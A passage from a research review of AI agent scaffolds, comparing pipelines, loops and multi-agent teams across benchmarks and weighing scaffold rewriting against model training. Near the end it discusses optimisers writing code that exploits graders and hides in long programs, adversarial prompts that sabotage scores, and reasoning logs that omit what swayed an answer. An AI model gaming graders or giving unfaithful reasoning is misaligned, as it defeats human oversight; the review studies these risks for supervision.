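so a hundredfold saving is worth $\log 100 / \log 10 = 2$ years of progress. A threefold saving is worth about six months. The result is sensitive to the assumed rate: if prices fell only threefold a year, the hundredfold saving would be worth more than four years.

The same conversion works for a readable agent that costs more than its rival. If a pipeline needed three times the money to match a trained agent, then in about six months it could match the trained agent's current performance at the trained agent's current price. The trained agent would also get cheaper over that time, so the pipeline would stay about six months behind. The extra cost would be durable in the sense used here, but many users could accept it.

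Scaffolds also explained more of the variation in the data than models did. This seems to contradict Bulut's estimate that the model accounts for 88% of the variance in ability on Terminal-Bench and the scaffold for only 8%. The two analyses measure different things, however. Gundlach and colleagues worked with the logit of accuracy, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, which counts a rise from 94% to 95% almost five times as much as one from 50% to 51%. Their regression went in steps:

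1. They predicted the logit from the log of the price and the benchmark alone, which gave an adjusted $R^2$ (the share of variance explained, with a penalty for extra variables) of 0.519.
2. They added a separate term for each model and noted how much the adjusted $R^2$ rose.
3. They went back to the first regression, added a term for each scaffold instead, and compared the two rises.

They added the terms in stages because most of the scaffolds run on only one benchmark, so in a single regression a scaffold could look good just because its benchmark was easy. But stronger models usually cost more, so the price term probably absorbs much of their advantage before the model terms enter. The finding therefore concerns what explains performance at a given price, whereas Bulut's estimate doesn't hold price fixed.

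Gundlach and colleagues call their work a first pass, and Claude Opus carried out the analysis under their guidance. Every comparison uses the same generalist scaffold as its baseline, so a worse baseline would have made all the others look better. The specialist scaffolds may also be overfitted to their benchmarks. Many of them are quite general in design, so a specialist scaffold isn't necessarily a pipeline. The data also don't show whether the readable ones did better.

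The effects also differed between models. On ScienceAgentBench, a set of scientific programming tasks, a self-debugging scaffold made models cheaper to run and more accurate. On GAIA, a research scaffold called HF Open Deep Research helped some models and hurt others, and any two models had only about a 58% chance of staying in the same order. A trend that depended only on a model's strength would be hard to find in data like these.

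### Five models on GAIA

One study set out to test whether stronger models are less sensitive to their scaffolds. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, registered the forecasts in advance and then ran five models in three scaffolds:

- a ReAct loop, as supplied with a standard testing package;
- a team in which a planner writes the next steps, an actor carries them out with tools, and a rater accepts the answer or sends it back;
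- a planner that writes a full plan without using any tools, followed by an executor that works from the plan.

Each model attempted 53 easier questions (Level 1) and 86 harder ones (Level 2) three times each. Of 6,255 planned runs, 5,907 finished. Many of the rest failed because Anthropic's service returned an error code, which mostly affected the two structured scaffolds. The table gives Level 2 accuracy without the 314 runs affected by this error, and the last column shows how the gap changes if those runs count as failures.

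| Model | Loop | Planner, actor, rater | Planner, then executor | Gap between best and worst | Gap with faulted runs as failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.4% | 50.7% | 24.5% | 26 points | 20 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.3% | 74.4% | 71.0% | 22 points | 10 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.8% | 83.7% | 82.4% | 28 points | 14 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.4% | 75.2% | 86.0% | 17 points | 17 points |
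| GPT-5.5 | 76.4% | 77.9% | 82.2% | 6 points | 6 points |

Starace forecast that frontier models would show smaller gaps than mid-tier models, but Opus, the strongest of the three Claude models, had the largest gap of all. The forecast held among the Claude models only at Level 1, where the gaps were 25 points for Haiku, 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus. Starace offers two explanations and can't decide between them. A poor scaffold may waste more of a strong model's ability when the task is hard, or Opus may have had little room to improve on the easier questions.

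The fault makes the size of Opus's gap uncertain. It occurred after the testing software had trimmed web addresses from a run's history, so it probably affected long runs more than short ones. If the long runs were also on hard questions, excluding them makes the structured scaffolds look better than they are. The true gap is probably between 14 and 28 points.

A bigger problem is that the scaffolds had different tools. Starace had planned to give them all the same ones, but the loop kept its package's web browser and lacked the search tool and text editor that the other two had. Opus's 28 points therefore reflect both the tools and the structure. Only the two structured scaffolds had matching tools. Their Level 2 scores differed by 26 points for Haiku, 3 for Sonnet and 1 for Opus, a pattern Starace had forecast. Outside the Claude family, they differed by 11 points for Gemini and 4 for GPT-5.5.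 But this comparison leaves out the loop, so it can't show whether structure became less useful.

Starace also turned reasoning off for every model to save money. As with DAGent, the plain loop might have gained the most from leaving it on.

Even so, the study offers some support for transparent design. At Level 2, every model scored highest with a scaffold that had fixed roles and a written plan. Gemini with a planner and an executor was the most accurate combination and the cheapest, at $0.23 per correct answer.

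### A specialist scaffold on two generations of model

Rodionov (2026), in *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents*, came closer to testing for a trend by running the same scaffolds on GPT-5.5 and its successor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The main test was ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive visual puzzles whose rules the agent has to discover. The score combines how many levels the agent completes with how few actions it needs, relative to a human reference.

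Both agents in the table below use OpenAI's Codex. The general agent has the same code and instructions for every environment and decides how to organise its work. The specialist agent sorts its records by level and attempt, must maintain a written description of how the game works, and has a script that restarts lost games. These procedures give it no extra facts about the games, and the general agent had enough information and tools to set them up itself.

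| Model and reasoning effort | General agent | Specialist agent | Specialist's lead | Share of the shortfall removed | Specialist's cost, relative to the general agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high | 34.9% | 53.2% | 18 points | 28% | 4.5 times |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 52.4% | 71.1% | 19 points | 39% | 3.2 times |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra high | 77.3% | 92.2% | 15 points | 66% | 1.6 times |
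| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum | 91.0% | 97.9% | 7 points | 76% | 1.5 times |

The specialist scaffold added far fewer points with the strongest set-up, but it removed nearly three times as large a share of the remaining shortfall from 100%, so whether it mattered less depends on the measure. The same is true of DAGent's results, to a lesser degree.

Anyone who claims that scaffolds matter less as models improve has to specify whether they mean the gain in points or the share of failures removed. Both measures are valid. The gain in points shows how many more tasks will succeed, but the share may matter more to someone who needs a reliable agent, since removing three quarters of the failures means the agent fails a quarter as often.

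The specialist scaffold's relative cost also fell, from 4.5 times the general agent's to 1.5 times. But the specialist agent always cost more, so Rodionov's experiments can't separate the benefit of better procedures from that of more computation. The specialist scaffold was also developed from earlier work on the same benchmark, so it may suit these 25 public games better than new ones.

Small changes accounted for a good part of the lead. When Rodionov gave the general agent only the restart script, it recovered 34% to 60% of the difference. The agent already had instructions on when to restart, so the script only made sure it followed them. This modestly supports putting rules in code, which people can read, even with a strong model.

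The general agent in the table also includes an earlier improvement of this kind. One sentence in its instructions tells it to stop and report when it is unsure how to proceed. A script replies to each report by telling it to carry on. Compared with an instruction to keep working until the task was done, this raised the ARC-AGI-3 score by 1.4 to 7.3 points. It also helped in seven of eight comparisons on a set of maze games. On Terminal-Bench, the effect ranged from −1.5 to +2.3 points.

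Other studies support the idea that scaffolds help weak models more. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), strong models such as Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 built scaffolds for two smaller models, and the weaker one, GPT-5.4-mini, gained much more than Gemini 3.5 Flash. BigToM, a benchmark that tests reasoning about what other people believe, accounted for 96% of Gemini's gain. Extra rules and prompts sometimes disrupted answers Gemini would have got right. The strong models also used less fixed code in Gemini's scaffolds and left more of the work to Gemini. Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) likewise found in *Single-agent or Multi-agent Systems?* that the advantage of several agents over one shrinks as models improve.

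### Tasks that reward a division of labour

The value of structure depends on the task as well as the model, which makes any trend harder to see. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared one agent with four kinds of team across six benchmarks and nine models, in 260 configurations with matched computing budgets. On a test of financial analysis, a team with a central coordinator raised average accuracy from 34.9% to 63.1%. On PlanCraft, a planning test based on crafting items in Minecraft, every kind of team scored 39% to 70% lower than a single agent, in relative terms.

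Two runs from the study show why. To craft a wall from diorite, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved six blocks into place and crafted the item. The team assigned one agent to research the recipe, another to check an inventory that all the agents could already see, and a third to do the crafting, which was the only job that needed doing. In the financial task, by contrast, separate agents could study news, company filings and effects on operations at the same time, before the coordinator combined their findings.

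Kim and colleagues also found, as a rule of thumb, that adding agents tends to do more harm than good once a single agent scores above about 45% on a task. If the rule held generally, it would largely answer whether scaffolds matter less as models improve, because better models would pass that threshold on more tasks. But Anthropic's ten-agent team improved on a single agent that already scored over 90% on BrowseComp. The team had a larger budget than the single agent, so the rule may still hold when budgets are equal.

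Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, tested the rule on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telephone company. The multi-agent team had an orchestrator that talked to the customer, a database agent and a policy adviser. Of the 13 combinations of model and business that passed their basic checks, the team did worse than a single agent in 12 and about as well in the other. The team scored 13 and 22 points lower in the two combinations where the single agent was clearly below 45% and the rule therefore predicted a benefit.

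This is weak evidence against structure in general, because the team of agents had a serious flaw. Only the database agent could see the tool descriptions, so the orchestrator gave orders without knowing what was possible. When ordered to change a record, the database agent did exactly what the order said only 25% of the time. Yang and Shi later gave the orchestrator the descriptions, which raised the figure to 72% in a small trial, but they didn't repeat the main experiment. The failure is still a useful example of information lost between stages.

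A pipeline can do better than a single agent on one kind of task and worse on another, even when both use the same model. *Do More Agents Help?* (Fu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compares a single-agent scaffold with six multi-agent ones, all running GPT-4.1. One of the six, Jarvis, has four fixed stages: planning the tasks, choosing an executor for each, carrying them out and writing the response. On GAIA, Jarvis answered 46.7% of the questions correctly, against 37.6% for the single agent, and used 28% fewer tokens. That lead is only 15 questions and comes from one run. On ten other benchmarks, mostly of mathematics, reading and short programs, Jarvis averaged 69.3% and the single agent 76.7%.

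Only EvoAgent, which revises its agents' prompts as it runs, beat the single agent overall on those ten benchmarks. It scored about 3 points higher and used 27% more tokens. ChatEval, a scaffold in which several agents discuss an answer, used more than four times the single agent's tokens and scored slightly lower. Fu and colleagues checked 371 of ChatEval's school mathematics problems and found that the discussion had turned 36 correct first answers into wrong ones and corrected only 6. The main study used a single model from 2025, so it can't show whether newer models discard less of their own correct work.

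A single agent may also keep some of the benefit of separate roles. *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026) converted teams of agents into one agent with a library of written skills. On three benchmarks, the single agent was about as accurate as the team and used 54% fewer tokens on average. A supervisor could still read the skills, but there would be no messages between agents to read.

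### What a test over time would need

Nearly all of these studies compare strong and weak models at a single point in time. Gundlach and colleagues say they have too little data over time to judge whether scaffolds have improved or how much room for improvement is left. They expect scaffolds to stay important or become more so, though they admit that future models might build whatever tools they need as they go.

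Comparing different models at one point in time can't separate the effect of a model's strength from that of its other traits. Starace's two highest scorers in the plain loop come from Google and OpenAI, while the other three models come from Anthropic. The top two models' smaller gaps could reflect their strength, their training or the way each handles the tools. Such comparisons also miss changes in the scaffolds. Anthropic's engineers removed some parts of their application-building scaffold as models improved and kept others, so the scaffold that suits next year's model may not have been built yet.

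There is also a statistical trap. It seems natural to plot each model's gain from a scaffold against its score in a plain loop and look for a downward slope. But the gain is the scaffold's score minus the loop's score, so a lucky result in the loop makes the model look stronger and the gain look smaller at the same time. Yang and Shi show that if the true slope is $\beta$, the fitted slope tends towards

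$$\lambda\beta - (1-\lambda), \qquad \lambda = \frac{\sigma_p^2}{\sigma_p^2+\sigma_e^2},$$

where $\sigma_p^2$ is the variance of the models' true scores and $\sigma_e^2$ is the variance of the measurement error. The formula assumes that the errors in the two scores are independent.

Frontier models often score close together, which makes the problem worse. Suppose their true scores and the measurement error each have a standard deviation of 3 points. Then $\lambda = 0.5$, and the fitted slope is −0.5 even if the scaffold helps every model equally. A model that scores 6 points higher in the loop would appear to gain 3 points less from the scaffold.

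The remedy is to measure each model's strength on different tasks from those used to measure the gain. When Yang and Shi did this, they got a slope of −0.41 with a 95% interval from −1.51 to +0.68, which is compatible with a steep decline, no change or an increase. Before the experiment, they had used simulations to estimate a 94% chance of detecting a slope of −0.3, but the simulations left out how differently each model would behave in each business.

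A better test would follow several generations of models from the same developer and run each one in the same set of scaffolds, including a real pipeline. One version of the pipeline would stay unchanged, to show whether old structure starts to hurt performance. Engineers would revise a second version for each new model, within a fixed budget, to show whether any structure still helps. All the scaffolds would have the same tools and spending limits, with reasoning turned on. Scores for one attempt and for many should be reported separately, as *Inside the Scaffold* (2026) recommends, because a pipeline that picks the best of 40 patches can beat an agent that writes better individual patches.

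The test would also need many model generations to detect a slow trend. Suppose each generation's gap has a standard error of 4 points, roughly what two independent runs of 300 tasks would give. With four generations, the standard error of the trend is $4/\sqrt{5} \approx 1.8$ points per generation, so the gap would have to shrink by about 3.5 points per generation before anyone could be confident that it was shrinking. With eight generations, a decrease of about 1.2 points per generation would be enough.

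To measure the capability gap, the test would also have to include the best end-to-end trained agent of each generation. Otherwise it would show only whether pipelines keep up with loops around the same model, and both could be falling behind an agent trained for the task.

Researchers could build part of this record from existing models, but some are disappearing. Kim and colleagues couldn't run Claude Sonnet 3.7 on two of their six benchmarks because Anthropic had retired it, and Yang and Shi lost access to one version of a small Qwen model halfway through their study. Models with downloadable weights are safer, as long as someone keeps a copy. Newer models may also have seen the answers to old benchmarks in training, which would raise their scores in every scaffold and make the differences between scaffolds look smaller than they are.

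## Whether improving the scaffold can replace training the model

If rewriting a scaffold could match training, people without access to a model's weights could keep up with developers, and their changes would all be text or code that a person can read. Rewriting by hand is slow, as Anthropic's engineers found when they removed parts of their own scaffold one at a time. Since 2025, several research groups have instead had a language model read the logs of earlier runs and edit the prompts or code.

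### Growing a scaffold from its failures

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Grow the Harness, Not the Context*, keep a model and its tools fixed and change only the code around them. At the start, this code can call the model and the tools but contains no strategy, not even an agent loop. For each benchmark, they use 200 tasks for learning, 50 for deciding which changes to keep and 50 for the final score. A stronger model, the optimiser, then improves the code in rounds:

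1. The scaffold works through the learning tasks until it has a small batch of failures (four or eight, depending on the benchmark). A log records which functions ran in each one.
2. The optimiser reads the logs and edits the code to fix the whole batch together. It may change the main function and any others that ran in a failed task, and it may add new ones, up to ten functions in all. It may not write task names or answers into the code.
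3. The new scaffold tries the failed tasks again. Tasks that it solves leave the batch, and the others get up to five repair attempts.
4. After a set number of repairs, the scaffold runs on the 50 tasks reserved for accepting changes. If it solves fewer than the last accepted version did, the program undoes everything since that version.

The separate final tasks matter because a version can be accepted by luck. With 50 tasks and a success rate near 40%, the standard deviation of a score is about 7 percentage points.

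Li and colleagues compared the grown scaffolds with a plain loop that used the same models and tools. BrowseComp-Plus is the search benchmark from the DAGent experiments, and WebArena-Verified is a corrected version of WebArena.

| Benchmark | Model | Loop | Grown scaffold | Model calls per task, loop | Model calls per task, grown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp-Plus | gpt-oss-120b | 40.0% | 49.3% | 32.7 | 6.0 |
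| BrowseComp-Plus | gpt-oss-20b | 40.0% | 39.3% | 24.8 | 6.0 |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Qwen3.5-4B | 12.0% | 29.3% | 29.6 | 5.5 |
| WebArena-Verified | gpt-oss-120b | 30.0% | 45.3% | 26.3 | 3.8 |
| WebArena-Verified | gpt-oss-20b | 12.7% | 44.7% | 22.3 | 1.8 |
| WebArena-Verified | Qwen3.5-4B | 6.7% | 45.3% | 37.8 | 5.4 |

The grown scaffolds also cut the cost of model calls by 74% to 99%. Most of the 95% intervals extend about 12 points on either side of the score, so the lead with gpt-oss-120b on BrowseComp-Plus could be due to chance, but the gains with the 4-billion-parameter model are too large for that.

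On BrowseComp-Plus, the optimiser turned the code into a pipeline that writes queries, gathers and compresses evidence, and checks the answer, though nobody had told it to build one. With the two gpt-oss models, nearly every task took exactly six model calls. In DAGent's tests, a graph fixed in advance did about as well as a loop, and the same seems to hold here for the larger models, at a much lower cost.

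The WebArena result is more specialised. The score hardly depends on the model, which suggests that the code accounts for most of it. Much of that code consists of separate routines for a shop, a forum and a map site. Li and colleagues spread their samples across the benchmark's task templates, so many of the final tasks may be variations on the learning tasks. The scaffold might be of little use on other websites.

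### Rewriting prompts instead of training

In *GEPA*, Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained a model for comparison, which Li and colleagues didn't do. GEPA rewrites a system's prompts without changing its control flow. It runs one version of the system on a few tasks. A model then reads the logs and any written feedback, such as a compiler's error message, and rewrites the prompt for one step. If the score on those few tasks rises, GEPA tests the new version on a validation set. It builds on versions that are best on at least one validation task, because always building on the version with the best overall score tended to get stuck.

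For example, in one step of a question-answering pipeline, the model writes a second search query after reading a summary of the first search's results. The original prompt for this step was a single line naming the inputs and the output. GEPA's version is about a page long and includes instructions for finding what the first search missed. Under these instructions, if the summary gives the population of a small parish but the question is about the wider region, the model should search for the region.

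Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with GRPO on Qwen3-8B. GRPO had 24,000 attempts on every benchmark.

| Benchmark | Before | GRPO | GEPA | GEPA's attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions needing several documents) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 3,593 |
| HoVer (checking claims) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | 7,051 |
| PUPA (protecting private data) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 | 2,426 |
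| AIME-2025 (competition mathematics) | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 | 1,839 |
| Average | 45.2 | 48.9 | 54.9 | 3,936 |

GEPA scored higher on five of the six benchmarks with about a sixth of the attempts. Each attempt gave it more information, because a pass-or-fail reward carries at most one bit, while an error message may identify the faulty line. This is an advantage when each attempt takes a lot of time or compute.

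The comparison still overstates GEPA's advantage, for two reasons. First, GEPA started from such a bare prompt that a careful person could probably have got some of the gain by writing better instructions. Second, the GRPO training was light. Agrawal and colleagues note that other projects use up to hundreds of thousands of attempts, and GRPO's gain of one point on HotpotQA suggests that the training had barely begun to work. They mostly trained a small set of added weights, though training all the weights gave a similar result.

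Prompts that GEPA writes for one model can also improve another. Its prompts for Qwen3-8B raised the average score of GPT-4.1 Mini, a closed model from another company, from 53.0 to 62.0. Prompts written for GPT-4.1 Mini itself raised that score to 65.2.

### Searching over whole programs

*Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026) uses a coding agent, Claude Code with Opus 4.6, to rewrite entire scaffold programs. The agent can search a folder containing the code, scores and full logs of every earlier version. On a text-classification test with gpt-oss-120b, the scaffold it found scored 48.6%, against 40.9% for the best hand-designed one, and added less than a quarter as much text to the model's context. On nine datasets not used in the search, it led by 2.9 points.

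Meta-Harness scored 56.7% on the search tasks, and luck doesn't explain its success. When Lee and colleagues generated new scaffolds independently, with the same number of tests but no learning from earlier attempts, the best one scored 44.2%. The logs mattered most, since the best scaffold scored 41.3% when the agent could read only code and scores, and adding summaries of the logs didn't help.

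The result on Terminal-Bench 2.0 is much weaker evidence. Meta-Harness scored 76.4% with Opus 4.6, against 74.7% for Terminus-KIRA, one of the two scaffolds it started from. But the search used the same 89 tasks as the final evaluation, and the lead is about one and a half tasks. Lee and colleagues checked the code for text that gave away particular tasks, which would catch hard-coded answers but not a design that happens to suit those tasks.

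*AutoSaddler* (2026) reports that a later optimiser reached 72.3% on its development tasks after about 1,000 attempts, while GEPA and Meta-Harness levelled off at 64.6% and 61.5% after about 2,800.

### The 37 extra issues

*ReCreate* (Hao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much an unchanged model could gain from a better scaffold. It compares five open-source coding agents, all running GPT-4o, on the 300 issues of SWE-bench Lite. The best agent solved 147 issues, and the five between them solved 184. The paper treats the difference of 37 issues as the gain a better scaffold could achieve.

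That figure overstates the room for better design, because running the best agent again would probably have solved some of the 37 issues. Suppose the agent had a 30% chance on each attempt at 70 of the 300 issues, and always solved or always failed the rest. One run would solve 21 of the 70 on average, and five independent runs would solve about 58 at least once, a gain of 37 with no change to the scaffold. A gain of this size is realistic, since Kimi-Dev gained more percentage points from ten attempts in a loop.

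The differences between the five scaffolds weren't all luck. They solved only 52 issues in common, and each of the weaker four missed between 65 and 82 of the 184. Running the best agent five times would show how much of the 37 is due to design rather than luck. Even then, a single scaffold would have to combine the strengths of all five to gain that much. But a new scaffold might solve issues that none of the five could, so 37 isn't a firm upper limit.

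ReCreate uses Claude Opus 4.5 to write scaffolds for GPT-5-mini, usually from about 20 example tasks. Its scaffolds averaged 66.2% across 13 test sets, compared with 60.1% for the best of three general prompting methods designed by people. The gain over that method ranged from 1.4 points on issues from Django, a web framework, to 12.5 points on NumPy programming questions. The three methods are modest baselines, since none is a scaffold that experts built for the task.

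### A small trained model against prompted frontier models

The strongest opposing evidence comes from Yang, He-Yueya and Liang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents*. They used 12 tasks from Kaggle, a site for data-science competitions, in which an agent writes a program that makes predictions from data. They trained a very small model, Qwen2.5-3B, separately on each task with the reinforcement-learning algorithm PPO, for one to three days on eight graphics processors. They compared it mainly with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, its weights unchanged, running in AIDE, a scaffold that organises the model's attempts as a tree and saves the best solution.

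Claude started well ahead on many tasks but improved little. The small model finished ahead on eight of the 12 tasks, and on a ninth Claude never produced a valid entry. The small model's average advantage was 22%. Running GPT-4o in AIDE for 100 hours instead of 24 made little difference, so storing more experience in the scaffold did not replace training the model on it.

Several choices favoured the small model. Yang and colleagues picked tasks on which it could already produce a valid entry. They rewarded it during training for its score on the held-out data, then used the same score to pick the best of 128 final programs and report its result. They also trained a separate model for each of the twelve competitions, so the results don't show that any of these models would do well on a new one.

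The study compares training against a fixed scaffold, AIDE, not against one that an optimiser had improved for each task. The trained model also benefited from some scaffolding. A frozen copy of the model added print statements to the trained model's programs so that it earned partial credit for steps such as loading the data. In tests without these statements, training sometimes failed to produce any valid solution.

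### Both methods from the same starting point

Unlike the other studies, *WHALE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compares three ways of improving the same small Qwen3.5 model and scaffold: training the model on its own successful attempts, improving the scaffold with Meta-Harness, and alternating between the two.

On search questions, scaffold search alone and training alone reached about the same accuracy, but scaffold search needed less than 6% as many attempts as training. This count excludes the work of the model that wrote the scaffolds. On competition mathematics, scaffold search reached only 0.42% accuracy, compared with 15.42% for training.

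Changing the scaffold helped more in the search task because the scaffold controls which documents come back and how many. The changes raised the share of runs that found a document containing the answer from 27% to 61%. In mathematics, the 2-billion-parameter model ran into the length limit on 96% of its attempts, and new limits and reminders in the scaffold didn't fix this. Training reduced that figure to 31%. A frontier model would be unlikely to have this problem, so the mathematics result probably understates what scaffolds can do for larger models.

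Alternating scaffold search with training beat the better of the two alone by 7.7 to 10.1 points on search tasks, mathematics and chess puzzles. In mathematics, scaffold search started to help after the model had received a little training. Scaffold changes and training therefore seem to fix different faults, which limits how far one can replace the other.

### When each route wins

Rewriting the scaffold suits tasks where attempts are scarce but the causes of failure are clear from the logs. It needs few examples, and more examples soon add little. ReCreate scored 57.4% on SWE-bench Verified with 20 examples, 60.4% with 50 and 60.8% with 100. Training suits tasks that can be scored automatically when there is enough computing power for many thousands of attempts, especially if the model lacks a skill that instructions can't supply.

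Someone using a closed model may be able to change only the scaffold, and they still need a capable model to rewrite it. ReCreate failed to beat the human-designed methods in most fields when GPT-5-mini replaced Claude Opus 4.5 as the optimiser. The need for a capable model may be less of an obstacle for those who can train a small one. *Harness-Aware Self-Evolving* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to improve its own scaffold, with results comparable to Meta-Harness's on text classification.

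The number of tasks determines whether either investment pays off. Hao and colleagues put one run of ADAS, an earlier scaffold-search system, at about $500. If growing a scaffold cost the same, the BrowseComp-Plus scaffold with gpt-oss-120b would save 11.7 cents per task and pay for itself after about 4,300 tasks. The WebArena scaffold with gpt-oss-20b would save 0.7 cents per task and take about 69,000 tasks to pay for itself.

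Those tasks also have to resemble the ones used to improve the scaffold. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) improved a scaffold on three tasks about optimising computer systems. The gains carried over to similar tasks and to another model, but not clearly to unrelated research tasks.

The results support replacing a small amount of training with a better scaffold on a narrow set of tasks. They don't show that scaffold changes could replace the training behind a frontier agent, because none of these studies compared the two. The improved scaffolds also used models that were already extensively trained.

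### Whether machine-written scaffolds stay readable

The prompts are still easy to read. ReCreate's instructions for fixing Django issues grew from a five-step outline to a seven-step workflow with advice on editing files, using memory and testing the exact input from the bug report. A supervisor could read all of it in a few minutes.

However, a prompt's effect can be hard to predict even when the prompt is readable. Agrawal and colleagues also ran GEPA in reverse to search for harmless-looking additions that would lower a model's score. A prompt with stray facts about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins cut GPT-5 Mini's score on AIME-2025 from 76% to 10%, because the model started printing the placeholder for the answer instead of the answer.

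A different difficulty with code is its length. Lee and colleagues argue that overfitting is easier to spot in code than in weights, because a reader can see hard-coded answers or a long chain of special cases. Their argument is convincing for Meta-Harness, where each scaffold is a single file. But the optimiser in *Grow the Harness, Not the Context* is not allowed to delete existing functions, so its program tends to get longer. Li and colleagues drew diagrams of the finished programs to make them interpretable, but someone who reads only the diagram has to trust that it leaves out nothing important. Reviewing each change as it is made would be more manageable, because no change touches more than ten functions.

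Careful review matters because these methods optimise a whole system for its results, which Christiano's safety argument assumed nobody had done. An optimiser that sees the grader's feedback could write code that exploits the grader. Unlike a habit stored in weights, the exploit would be there for someone to find, but a longer program gives it more places to hide. Developers could discourage this by accepting a change only if it raises

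$$\text{score}(h) - \lambda \times \text{length}(h),$$

where $h$ is the scaffold and $\lambda$ sets how many points an extra line of code must earn. Length is only a rough stand-in for readability, since short code can be obscure. A more direct test would be to hide a shortcut in a grown scaffold and measure how often reviewers find it, and how long they take.

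## How transparent each kind of agent is

Accepting a less capable agent because people can read it makes sense only if reading it helps them supervise it. Whether it does depends on three properties that don't always come together:

- Readable control flow: a person can see from the code which step runs when, and what each step receives.
- Readable messages: the steps exchange text that a person can follow.
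- Faithful reasoning: the text a step writes reflects what actually produced its output.

Pipelines have readable control flow by design. Agent loops mostly lack it, though their logs are still readable text. Neither guarantees faithful reasoning, because a scaffold that makes a model write out its reasoning can't make the model rely on it.

*Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) tests a pipeline that illustrates the difference. Asked whether the band The Shins formed before the band Paramore, the model first splits the question into two, asking when each band formed. It answers each sub-question in a fresh context that contains nothing else, and gets 1996 and 2004. In the last step, the model receives the original question and both dates, and answers yes.

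Suppose the user had added, "I think the answer is no." Only the splitting step and the last step would receive this remark. If the last step then answered no because of it, the log would contain a sensible sequence of steps and two correct dates, but no mention of the user's opinion. A reader could at least notice that the dates contradict the answer. In some runs, though, the sub-answers supported more than one option, so a reader couldn't tell from the log what settled the choice. When the researchers added a wrong suggestion like this to every question, the pipeline's accuracy fell by 9.2 percentage points, and they never saw the suggestion mentioned in the written steps.

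### Answering sub-questions in separate contexts

Radhakrishnan and colleagues compared this pipeline with two ways of reasoning in a single context. One was ordinary chain of thought, and in the other the model wrote and answered sub-questions one after another. They tested a model with the same base as Claude 1.3 on 1,200 multiple-choice questions.

Nobody can directly observe which reasoning produced an answer, so researchers looked for indirect signs. They cut the reasoning short at each step and asked for an answer. If the model gives the same answer after the first few steps as it does after all of them, the later steps probably had little influence. They also inserted a mistake into one step, had the model continue from there, and checked whether the answer changed. Finally, they added wrong suggestions from the user.

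| | Chain of thought | Sub-questions in one context | Sub-questions in separate contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Sensitivity to cutting the reasoning short (higher is better) | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
| Answers changed by a planted mistake (higher is better) | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Accuracy lost to a wrong suggestion (lower is better) | 21.3 points | 29.1 points | 9.2 points |

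Using separate contexts gave the best results on all three tests of faithfulness, but accuracy was 4.2 points lower than with chain of thought. The model scored 79.7% with worked examples and no written reasoning, so using separate contexts lost two thirds of the accuracy gain from chain of thought.

The version with sub-questions in one context relied on its steps much more than chain of thought did, but the user's suggestion swayed it most. Writing sub-questions seems to make a model use its steps, and separate contexts seem to protect most of those steps from outside influence.

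These results come from one model, now several generations old, answering short questions. Even with separate contexts, two thirds of the planted mistakes left the answer unchanged, although some of those mistakes may not have mattered. The loss of accuracy isn't inevitable, since hiding context in a similar way made DAGent more accurate.

Separate contexts also give a supervisor some assurance that doesn't depend on the agent's reasoning being honest. For example, iCAT-agent's Patch Editor can't copy from tests it never sees, even if its stated reasoning is misleading. An ordinary loop keeps everything in one context, so the supervisor can't rule out that any earlier item influenced a later step.

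### When a step doesn't see enough

Hiding context from a step can also remove information it needs. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) measured how scaffolds change the answers of six models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. The questions tested social bias, truthfulness, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and the ability to refuse harmful requests without refusing harmless ones. Each model answered them directly and in three scaffolds: a ReAct loop, a critic that reviews the first answer, and a map-reduce pipeline. Map-reduce splits a question into parts, gives each part to a worker that sees nothing else, and combines the results.

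Gringras collected 62,808 responses and analysed 60,112 after excluding faulty records. The models gave safe answers 75.9% of the time when asked directly, 75.1% in the loop, 75.0% with the critic and 68.6% in map-reduce. The 7.3-point drop from direct questioning to map-reduce means one additional failure in about 14 questions ($1/0.073 \approx 14$).

Much of this drop appears to come from the question format. Most questions were multiple-choice, but the workers rarely saw the choices. In a sample of 150 map-reduce runs, half of the questions came with answer options, but only 8 of the 423 worker inputs included them. Gringras then added the options to every worker's prompt and tested five models on 200 questions about bias and truthfulness. The table gives the number of safe answers.

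| Model | Asked directly | Map-reduce | Map-reduce with options | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 189 | 157 | 186 | 91% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 162 | 101 | 141 | 66% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 169 | 134 | 156 | 63% |
| GPT-5.2 | 176 | 146 | 158 | 40% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 158 | 143 | 143 | 0% |

Across the five models, adding the options recovered 103 of the 173 lost answers (about 60%). Gringras warns against treating the rest as damage to the models' reasoning, because adding the options also changed the workers' prompts in other ways. In a separate experiment, asking the same safety questions as open-ended rather than multiple-choice questions raised scores by about 5 to 20 points, though the different grading method may explain part of the increase.

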